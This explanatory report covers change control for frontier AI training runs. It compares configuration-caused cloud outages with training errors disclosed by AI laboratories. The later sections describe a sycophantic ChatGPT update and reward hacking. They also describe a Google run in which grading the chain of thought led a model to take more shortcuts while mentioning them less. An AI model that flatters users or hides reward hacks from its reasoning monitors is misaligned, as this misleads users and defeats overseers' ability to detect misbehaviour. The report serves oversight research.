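# Change control for frontier AI training runs: what configuration-caused outages teach

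## Training runs, configuration and change control

Change control is the procedure an organisation follows to request, assess, approve, test, apply and record a change to a system. Companies that run large computer services need it because their own changes cause many of their incidents. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliable services, reports that new program versions and new configurations set off most of the company's incidents. A configuration is the settings and data files that determine how a system behaves and that can be changed without changing its program code. A small configuration change set off the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, which made many websites unreachable.

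Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, run a large system for months and adjust its settings as they go. A bad adjustment may crash the training run or waste computing time, which engineers usually notice quickly. It may also change what the finished model can do, which is much harder to detect.

### From pretraining to use

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the prediction error, or loss. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images in batches of 100.6 million tokens, or roughly 447,000 updates. During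 such a run, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state from which engineers can resume training.

Hyperparameters are training settings that people or scripts choose, rather than values the model learns. A common example is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. DeepSeek raised it to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 updates and held it there until the model had trained on 28 trillion tokens. It then lowered the rate to a tenth of that value by 40 trillion tokens and kept it low until the end of training.

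The data mix is the share of training text, or of training tasks, that comes from each source. DeepSeek used seven tokens of text-only data for every token of data that included images. Shares can change substantially within one run. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), English rises from 72.72% of the first pretraining stage to 90.24% of the last. These figures describe the mixture as designed, but the team stopped the first stage after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion scheduled tokens. The data can also change while the shares stay the same. In *No Second Run* (2026), an account of another model's training, each category keeps the same share across two consecutive stages, although the team had updated the underlying data sources.

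Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Before it, some developers add a phase of training on selected data, which researchers call midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) examines this phase in controlled experiments. DeepSeek's engineers began post-training by fine-tuning the model on sample answers, then used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a program that tests the model's code, or from a second model, called a grader, that judges the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a simpler source, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. Developers often combine several signals, and the weight of each is another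 setting.

Models that act as agents also train inside a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions. A coding scaffold may let the model open files, run commands and read error messages. DeepSeek trained its model in several scaffolds, including multiple versions of Anthropic's Claude Code. Customers run the finished model in whatever scaffold they prefer, so the configuration keeps changing after the parameters are fixed.

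Many settings, such as the learning rate, change on a schedule that the team wrote in advance. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another, a multiplier inside the network that falls gradually from two to one during pretraining to stop extreme values from building up. Such a schedule is part of the original configuration, and the changes that need control are departures from it. Both people and scripts can alter a run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an automatic detector that checked for sudden jumps in loss while DeepSeek trained two earlier models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. After a jump, the system returned to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily used a different method to assign tokens to parts of the network.

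### Dangerous capabilities and how developers test for them

A dangerous capability is a skill that could contribute to severe harm. A developer's frontier safety policy, or framework, sets out which of these capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR, an independent evaluator, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. As METR quotes it, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

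No single test shows whether a model has crossed such a line. The cheapest method is a set of written questions, designed with help from biology experts. Evaluators compare the model's answers with those of experts. A second method is to give the model part of the work. Anthropic, for example, tested how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet could automate work towards acquiring a pathogen. In an uplift trial, evaluators compare the results of novices who attempt a task with the model's help with those of people who work without it. This comes closest to the harm in question, but it needs recruits, supervisors and expert markers, so a laboratory can hardly repeat it at every checkpoint.

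A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best performance during testing, through better prompts, tools or additional training. It matters particularly in the middle of a run, because a model fresh from pretraining may contain a lot of knowledge but still answer questions badly. METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks and on the timing of tests in nine.

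### The change-control cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a detailed description of change control for ordinary information systems. Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues (2011), in *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, wrote the original, and the revised text from NIST (2019) divides the cycle into nine steps:

1. Someone requests the change. The prompt may be a user's complaint, a manager's wish or a supplier's update.
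2. Staff record the request.
3. They decide whether it needs control at all, since an organisation may exempt some kinds of change or approve them in advance.
4. People with technical knowledge of the system analyse what the change could do to its security.
5. Testers look for those effects, and for others that the analysis missed.
6. A board approves the request, turns it down or puts it on hold.
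7. Authorised staff apply the change and update the documentation.
8. Staff verify that the change went in correctly.
9. They close the request.

The body in step 6 is a group outside the team making a change that reviews it before it goes ahead. NIST calls it a configuration control board, and many organisations call it a change-advisory board. NIST suggests that two members may be enough for a simple, low-impact system and that a high-impact one may need at least three, but it says at least one authorised person other than the requester must vet each change. There is little evidence that such boards prevent failures, but an organisation can separate requester and approver without a large committee.

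Two other parts of the guide carry over directly to training. Access restrictions have to back up the procedure, because otherwise an engineer could change a setting without a request. Engineers may make an emergency change before the board reviews it, provided that the review follows as soon as is practical.

NIST treats the security analysis in step 4 as critical. An orderly process may save time and effort by itself, but it improves security only when someone examines how each change affects security. Similarly, a laboratory could follow all nine steps, ask at step 4 only about loss and training speed, and learn nothing about the model's dangerous capabilities.

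Operators of web services often add a canary release, in which they apply a change to a small part of the system first and extend it only if measurements stay normal. Google's engineers give the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If the team releases it to 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail, instead of the 20% that would fail in a full release. Comparing the canary with the rest of the service, called the control, shows that the team should pause and roll back the change. The engineers strongly advise running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's measurements.

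A training run has no small part where a change can be tried first, since every update goes into the same parameters. The nearest substitute is a branch run, a short trial that starts from a checkpoint and runs alongside the main run with the proposed change applied. Without a branch run, the team can only compare the model before the change with the model after it. Google's engineers consider before-and-after comparison risky even for web services. It is even weaker in training, because the model would have improved over that period without the change.

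Rollback returns a system to its last known good state, the most recent configuration or checkpoint shown to work. NIST tells organisations to keep old configurations partly for this purpose. For a web service, restoring the old settings often completes most of the recovery. In a training run, it affects only later training, and the parameters still carry the effects of the bad settings. To remove those effects, the team has to return to a checkpoint saved before the change and lose the training done since then.

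### An example run

A hypothetical developer plans a run of 20 trillion tokens, shorter than the DeepSeek runs above, with 2% of the tokens from life-science text. After 12 trillion tokens, the team finds the model weak on biology and asks to raise that share to 5% for the remaining 8 trillion.

| Life-science text | Original plan | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 trillion tokens | 240 billion | 240 billion |
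| Remaining 8 trillion tokens | 160 billion | 400 billion |
| Total | 400 billion | 640 billion |
| Share of the whole run | 2% | 3.2% |

This appears on a request form as a change of three percentage points. It increases the model's total exposure to life-science text by 60% and makes such text two and a half times as frequent for the rest of the run. The other sources lose only about 3% of their remaining tokens.

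The date of the request matters as much as the two percentages. Exposure rises by (1 − *f*) × (*q*/*p* − 1), where *p* is the old share, *q* is the new share and *f* is the fraction of the run already complete. Here that is 0.4 × 1.5, or 60%. The same request would have added 150% at the start of the run and 15% after 18 trillion tokens. A rule that sorts requests by percentage-point change would treat all three the same.

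Token counts are still a crude measure. The additional 240 billion tokens could be new documents or repeats of old ones, and could be school textbooks or detailed laboratory protocols. The count also gives early and late text equal weight, whereas developers sometimes save selected material for late in training. DeepSeek, for instance, added data from agents' work during midtraining to make its V4 models better at coding.

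### Why the change can pass unnoticed

Engineers watch the training loss most closely, and it is an average over everything in the batch. Suppose the change lowers the loss on life-science text by 0.10. That text makes up 5% of the batch, so the average falls by only 0.005, which ordinary variation between batches can hide. The average also moves because the mix has changed, since some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Google's engineers describe the same dilution in their canary example, where the errors are barely visible in the overall rate but obvious in a chart that separates the two versions. Splitting the loss by source would help in the same way, but a lower loss on biology papers does not measure whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

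General benchmarks are no better suited to the purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* reports results for the models after pretraining on world knowledge, language and reasoning, code and mathematics, and long documents, but none of these tests is aimed at a dangerous capability. DeepSeek may have tested for dangerous capabilities separately. A team that looked only at these general benchmarks, however, would probably judge the example change a success, because additional biology text could well raise the knowledge scores.

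In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had generally done well in standard evaluations, and users in a small trial had liked it, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Testers are less likely to notice a hazardous skill in this way, because it may not show in ordinary conversation at all.

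The team cannot infer the size of the effect from the 60% either. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and measured how many of the facts small models could recall. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Below the threshold, longer training helped little: at a 20% share, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which is best used for whatever lowers the total loss most. Facts from a rare source are not worth storing until the source is common enough, and then many of them become worth storing at about the same point.

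These thresholds do not transfer directly to the example because the biographies were artificial and uniform, the largest model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, and the critical share falls as models grow. A frontier model may already be past the threshold for most of biology at 2%, and the additional text would then bring gradual gains. But Gu and colleagues also found a sharp transition for one narrow skill, calculating slopes, within a broad mathematics collection. Life-science text covers many narrow subjects, and a few of the hazardous ones could be rare enough in the original mix to be just below their thresholds.

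## What cloud outages show about small configuration changes

Operators of large web services have long seen small changes cause large effects, and they often publish detailed accounts of serious outages. Four outages between July 2024 and November 2025 are especially useful for comparison. Each began with a change to settings or data that the company's safeguards failed to stop.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

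Cloudflare runs a network of servers between websites and their visitors, which passes on requests and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program. The model bases this estimate on a set of traits, called features, and a file on every server lists which features to use. A database query regenerated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly.

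At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in that database to improve security and reliability. Users already had implicit access to certain underlying tables, and the change made this access explicit so that the system could apply limits to each user separately (Cloudflare, 2025). The change also made the underlying tables appear in listings of the database's contents. The query behind the feature file listed every column of a table with a given name but did not specify the database, so it now found the underlying copies too and returned duplicate rows.

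The software on each server set aside memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare was using about 60, but the file with the duplicates exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but two copies of 60 features would make only 120. The number of features must have more than tripled, and the company does not explain the difference. The programmers had not provided for a file over the limit, so the program stopped and visitors saw error pages instead of websites.

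Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles their traffic, and only the new version crashed. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A bad training change is more like this silent failure than like the crash.

Engineers needed about two hours to trace the problem to the file. They were updating the database one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. The team suspected an attack, partly because there had been several very large ones recently. Cloudflare's status page runs on another company's systems, but it coincidentally went down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

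An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within minutes of the first errors, which Cloudflare dates to 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. Engineers first investigated a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the proxy, and at 13:05 they reduced the impact by routing around the proxy. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had an older version in place worldwide at 14:30, which restored most traffic. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard. The last services recovered at 17:06, ending Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

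The engineers had applied the permissions change gradually, but this gave little protection because they did not also distribute the file that the database produced gradually. One updated part of the database could therefore send a bad file to every server. The gradual update also made the fault intermittent and harder to diagnose.

### Old code and a new trigger

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also followed a staged release. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May Google began releasing a version with additional quota checks, one region at a time. The release went smoothly, but the faulty code never ran during it because no policy in use called for the new checks.

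Two weeks later, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and ran the new code, which could not handle a missing value, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The developers had included an emergency switch for the new checks, and the engineers had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Some large regions took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover because many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Google concluded that a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

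A configuration update also caused CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024. The company sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Between software releases, it sends out files of detection rules, which it classes as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule whose definition listed 21 input values when the program supplied only 20.

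This error had been present since February and did no harm while every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place. All the automated tests used a wildcard there, and so did the first four rules that CrowdStrike released to customers, in March and April, which worked normally (CrowdStrike, 2024). On 19 July it released two more, one of which required a particular value in the 21st place. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

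CrowdStrike had checked the new rules with a validator, but the validator, like the rules, wrongly assumed 21 inputs. The company did not release such files in stages at the time. Linux and macOS computers kept working because they do not use this file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. On 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the company's Windows installations were online again.

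The four earlier releases were poor evidence that the July rules were safe, because none of them had tested the 21st value. Similarly, if a training team has changed its data mix several times without trouble, and those changes involved only code and web text, they provide little evidence about the risk of adding life-science text.

### Health checks that finished too early

Azure Front Door is the Microsoft service that carries internet traffic to customers' applications through more than 210 sites. In October 2025 it already had much of the protection that the other companies lacked. A change to a customer's configuration went first to test sites and then to larger and larger groups of servers. Each group had to stay within strict limits on errors and delays before the next group received the change. After a successful rollout, the system saved the new configuration as the last known good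 copy for automatic rollback.

Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), who work on the service at Microsoft, explain in *Azure Front Door* how a faulty configuration passed all these checks on 29 October. A sequence of customer changes, processed by two versions of Microsoft's management software, produced incompatible data. Servers loaded the data and signalled that they were ready. A background process then removed the old configuration, and a bug in how it tracked which data were still in use crashed the server's main process. By then the faulty configuration had spread worldwide and replaced the last known good copy.

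InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* quotes Microsoft's earlier explanation that a software defect allowed the change to bypass validation. The engineers' later account is more specific and fits the order of events better, since it explains how the bad configuration could become the last known good one. If the later account is right, a company copying the design would need to change when it checks a configuration, not only make sure that the check runs.

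Customers began to notice problems at 15:45 UTC, and Microsoft's monitoring raised an alarm at 16:04, according to Mintlify (2025). Microsoft blocked further configuration changes at 17:30 and began restoring the last known good configuration ten minutes later. *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure* (mohitmishra786) reports that engineers first had to edit this saved configuration by hand. It is a personal blog post and a weak source, but engineers would have needed to make some such repair if the saved configuration was bad.

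Recovery lasted until 00:05, largely because the servers restarted slowly. A follow-up, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), attributed the delay to a defect that made servers discard their local store of processed configurations. The servers had to rebuild hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours.

Microsoft's servers now finish all their processing before they report success. Its engineers expect this to reveal similar faults within ten seconds at each stage. They also added a separate process to every server that handles no customer traffic and loads each new configuration first. In a January 2026 exercise, they gave this process a deliberately faulty configuration. It crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. The additional checks have slowed worldwide rollouts, which took 5 to 10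 minutes before the outage and about 45 after it. By March 2026, Microsoft had reduced this to about 20 minutes.

Another Azure service had a related failure in September 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes network gateways that counted as healthy before they had recovered their configuration. The update therefore moved to the backup gateways too early, and some customers lost both. In this case the last known good copies were sound, and each gateway went back to its local copy after about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch the current configuration.

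A test can come too early in a training run as well. If the team in the example run tests the model at 12.1 trillion tokens, the model will have seen only 3 billion of the 240 billion additional life-science tokens, so a normal result would be weak evidence about the finished model.

| Outage | What changed | Safeguard that did not stop it | What delayed detection | What limited or prolonged the harm |
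|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A detection rule used a 21st value | A validator with the same miscount | Wildcards hid the error for about five months | The rules went out without stages; recovery to about 99% took ten days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A new policy had blank fields | A region-by-region code release | The faulty code did not run for two weeks | An emergency switch helped; simultaneous restarts slowed large regions |
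| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Two software versions processed customers' changes | Health checks at every stage | The crash came after the checks | The last known good copy was bad; servers rebuilt their configurations |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database users gained explicit permissions | A gradual database update | The fault came and went, like an attack | An older file restored most traffic, once engineers knew to use it |

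In all four cases, the change triggered a fault in older code, so the size of the change did not indicate its risk. A reviewer who looked only at the change would have been unlikely to see the danger. To stop Cloudflare's permissions change, for example, someone would have had to know that an unrelated product relied on a query that did not specify a database name.

### Cloudflare's repairs and the outage they caused

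After the November outage and a second global outage on 5 December 2025, Cloudflare began a repair programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", and in 2026 it announced that the programme was complete. Its main part is Snapstone, a tool that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the effect and automatically reverses it if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for data files, such as the feature file, and for single settings, such as the one behind the December outage.

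Cloudflare also changed its programs so that when they cannot read a configuration file, they keep the old configuration where possible. If there is no usable old copy, each program either lets traffic through with reduced functions or stops it, depending on what its team chose in advance. Some systems now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and updates reach customers on the free plan first. Engineers have emergency access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

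Cloudflare turned the lessons into written coding rules, and AI reviewers check new code against them. One rule forbids the programming shortcut that caused the November crash. Cloudflare says the completed work would have avoided both global outages. This is plausible, since the measures directly target the known causes, but it is the company's own judgement about two past events and does not show how well the system will handle a new kind of fault.

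The programme itself led to an outage on 20 February 2026, before it was complete. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. Staff had been removing unwanted prefixes by hand, and the programme aimed to automate risky manual work like this. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe the new clean-up task that engineers wrote to remove the prefixes. It was supposed to filter its request to prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty. The server ignored the empty filter and returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

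Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but not the task running on its own, and the artificial data in its test environment did not expose the error. The task started at 17:56 UTC. Engineers began looking into failures at 18:13, and one of them stopped the task at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, is an hour shorter.

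When the engineer stopped the task, about 3,200 prefixes, or three-quarters of the total, were still in service. The task had been working through the list step by step, removing an average of 22 prefixes a minute, and would have needed almost two and a half more hours to finish. No health check interrupted it. The remaining prefixes stayed in service because deletion was slow and someone noticed in time. Cloudflare now plans to stop changes automatically when they go too fast or too far.

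A gradual rollout protects only the systems that the change hasn't reached by the time someone notices a problem. In Azure's case, a worldwide rollout took 5 to 10 minutes and the alarm came 19 minutes after customers first had trouble, so the stages were too short for the alarm to stop the rollout. A slower rollout helps only if the fault appears in the early stages and someone is measuring something that would reveal it.

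Stopping the clean-up task did not undo its changes. Customers could restore many prefixes themselves, and Cloudflare restored others in bulk. For about 300 prefixes, the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, so engineers had to send those settings to every server again.

### How often configuration changes cause outages

The four cases show that a small change can bring down a global service despite validation, staged rollouts and health checks. They are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because companies publish long reviews of failures that many customers noticed but have less reason to describe a bad setting that a test caught. Companies also rarely count the changes that did no harm.

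Google says that new program versions and new configurations trigger most of its incidents, but this describes only one company and does not separate code from configuration. Even knowing the exact share of incidents caused by configuration would not show how risky a single change is. Suppose a company makes 100,000 configuration updates and 100 hardware replacements in a year. Ten of the updates and five of the replacements cause incidents. Configuration then accounts for two-thirds of these incidents, but each hardware replacement is 500 times as likely to cause one.

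The published accounts give little information about how many changes go well. At one file every five minutes, Cloudflare's query produces about 105,000 feature files a year. Cloudflare also reports deploying the system that runs its customers' programs more than 50 times in one week. CrowdStrike had released four rules of the relevant type before releasing two more in July, and one of the six caused the crash. Six rules are too few to generalise from, especially since they attracted attention because one of them failed.

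"Configuration change" is also a loose category. Someone classifying the Google outage could attribute it to the policy with blank fields or to the code that could not handle them. Cloudflare calls its February task a piece of configuration, although the task was new code. In a system that changes every few minutes, almost any failure will closely follow some change, whether or not that change caused it.

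Some outages are not caused by a single new setting. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes one such outage, the failure of its email and office services on 12 November 2026. A hidden Windows defect affected only the configuration its email servers used, and it emerged under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another product had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal. A rule requiring approval for each new setting might not have prevented the outage.

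Official inquiries, such as those that followed the Rogers outage in Canada and the Optus outage in Australia, reduce one source of selection bias because the company is not the only one deciding what the public learns. But an inquiry still happens only after a failure, so to estimate the risk per change, researchers would need complete change logs from several companies, including changes that caused no problems and changes that a safeguard stopped.

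The cases are reason enough not to exempt a change to a training run from review just because it is small. They do not justify a long review of every small change, since most configuration changes probably do no harm and reviewers have limited time.

### When delay is also dangerous

In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press on a cluster of failures in November 2026 that affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The companies and the government said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

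The NSA case is the most clearly connected to urgent patching. In October, researchers found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not come back up as expected after staff patched them. In *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, Matishak (2026) reported that the agency's internal classified network was disrupted for three days.

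The Associated Press says AI helped detect the PHP flaws. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the NSA's maintenance. Either way, AI tools are finding flaws faster, and operators have to install more patches at short notice. Grantham-Philips and her colleagues do not attribute the other November failures to this pressure, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own.

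Delaying a security patch leaves a known weakness open to attackers, so a slow approval process can increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. But some urgent changes can still be released in stages. Microsoft updates Azure Front Door's lists of attack signatures and suspicious addresses every day, and it still releases the updates in several stages with more than 12 hours of observation. The service's two October outages came from customers' configuration changes, which it was sending around the world in minutes.

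Most proposals to change a training run are less urgent than a security patch. In the example, no attacker gains anything if life-science text stays at 2% for another week. The main drawback of waiting is that the run uses more of its remaining tokens on the old mix, or that expensive computers sit idle if the team pauses it.

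## Unnoticed training changes at AI laboratories

Between May 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed training errors that their existing checks had missed. The errors changed how a model behaved, or how much its developer could learn from the model's written reasoning, but none stopped a run or made a model unusable.

### Changes that looked good one at a time

The April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the model flatter its users, consisted of several changes. OpenAI builds such updates from many small adjustments to post-training, which staff test separately and then combine into one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

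OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably added to the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Two changes that are acceptable separately can combine badly. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal, and two changes each add 0.2 to the flattering answer's total. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1, so training still favours it, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training favours that answer instead.

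OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI has no evidence of a broad effect.

Testing the parts separately was only one weakness. Staff also evaluated the combined model, but the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI was extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress. People at the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work had yet become a release test. The experts who try out each model by hand were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and some of them worried more about the change in tone and style.

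OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than some testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI now considers the release a mistake and has committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when it cannot measure them precisely. The testers deserve some credit, but they probably seem more perceptive in hindsight than they were. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI does not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

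### A reward that spread beyond one personality

The second case developed over months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to often use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model, "Nerdy", was playful and enthusiastic about science. OpenAI trained this personality with a reward signal that applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. That signal happened to give higher scores to answers with creature metaphors.

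The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

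Use of the creature words rose more with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time the team looked at where they occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as without that personality. The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training answers that contained the words with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with the words.

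The reward applied only to conversations with the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in conversations without them. This supports the company's conclusion that the habit transferred from Nerdy conversations to others, although repeating the training without the reward would have been a stronger test.

A habit that a model learns in one situation through reinforcement learning can appear in others. Developers also fine-tune models on answers that models have written. If some of those answers mention goblins, a model trained on them becomes more likely to mention goblins, and developers may then use its answers for fine-tuning too.

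In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the references.

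OpenAI contrasts the goblin mentions with faults that cause a sudden drop in an evaluation and can be traced to a specific change. The mentions were harmless and easy to count. Even so, the team had to extend its list to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. If the reward had instead made the model slightly too confident, the team would have had no odd word to search for.

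### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

The remaining cases involve the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor this reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, because an overseer who reads it can catch misbehaviour. If a grader reads the reasoning during training and marks down a plan to cheat, the model can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and the grader may not be able to tell which has happened.

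Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error of the same kind at Anthropic had exposed reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training.

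Before a training run, Anthropic looked for tasks that the model could cheat on and for rewards that did not match the instructions. During the run, a monitor examined the model's attempts. In Anthropic's test on realistic examples of cheating, a key part of this monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alarm. These checks look for flawed tasks and bad behaviour, but a grader that receives too much information may not cause either at first, so the checks could miss it.

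OpenAI similarly let graders read the reasoning by mistake in part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect such grading automatically and scanned its past training runs. A much simpler test can also expose the error by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the score changes.

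Google's case most clearly shows what such an error can do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety documentation. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's researchers later returned to it to estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought.

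Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This compares only two runs, but the direction is what one would expect.

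The 61% figure exaggerates the decline in shortcuts the model mentioned. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model was still mentioning most of its shortcuts, but apparently in fewer words. A team that searched the reasoning for such terms would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

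### The dispute over accidental grading

OpenAI concluded that its own error probably had no substantial effect. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reviewed a draft of OpenAI's analysis, and OpenAI added information in response to Redwood's questions.

OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two versions of the grader without access to the reasoning agreed when their instructions differed slightly. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well an overseer can use the reasoning to detect certain properties of the model's behaviour. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, several amounts of training with graded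 reasoning did not change the properties the researchers measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the error had in any released model.

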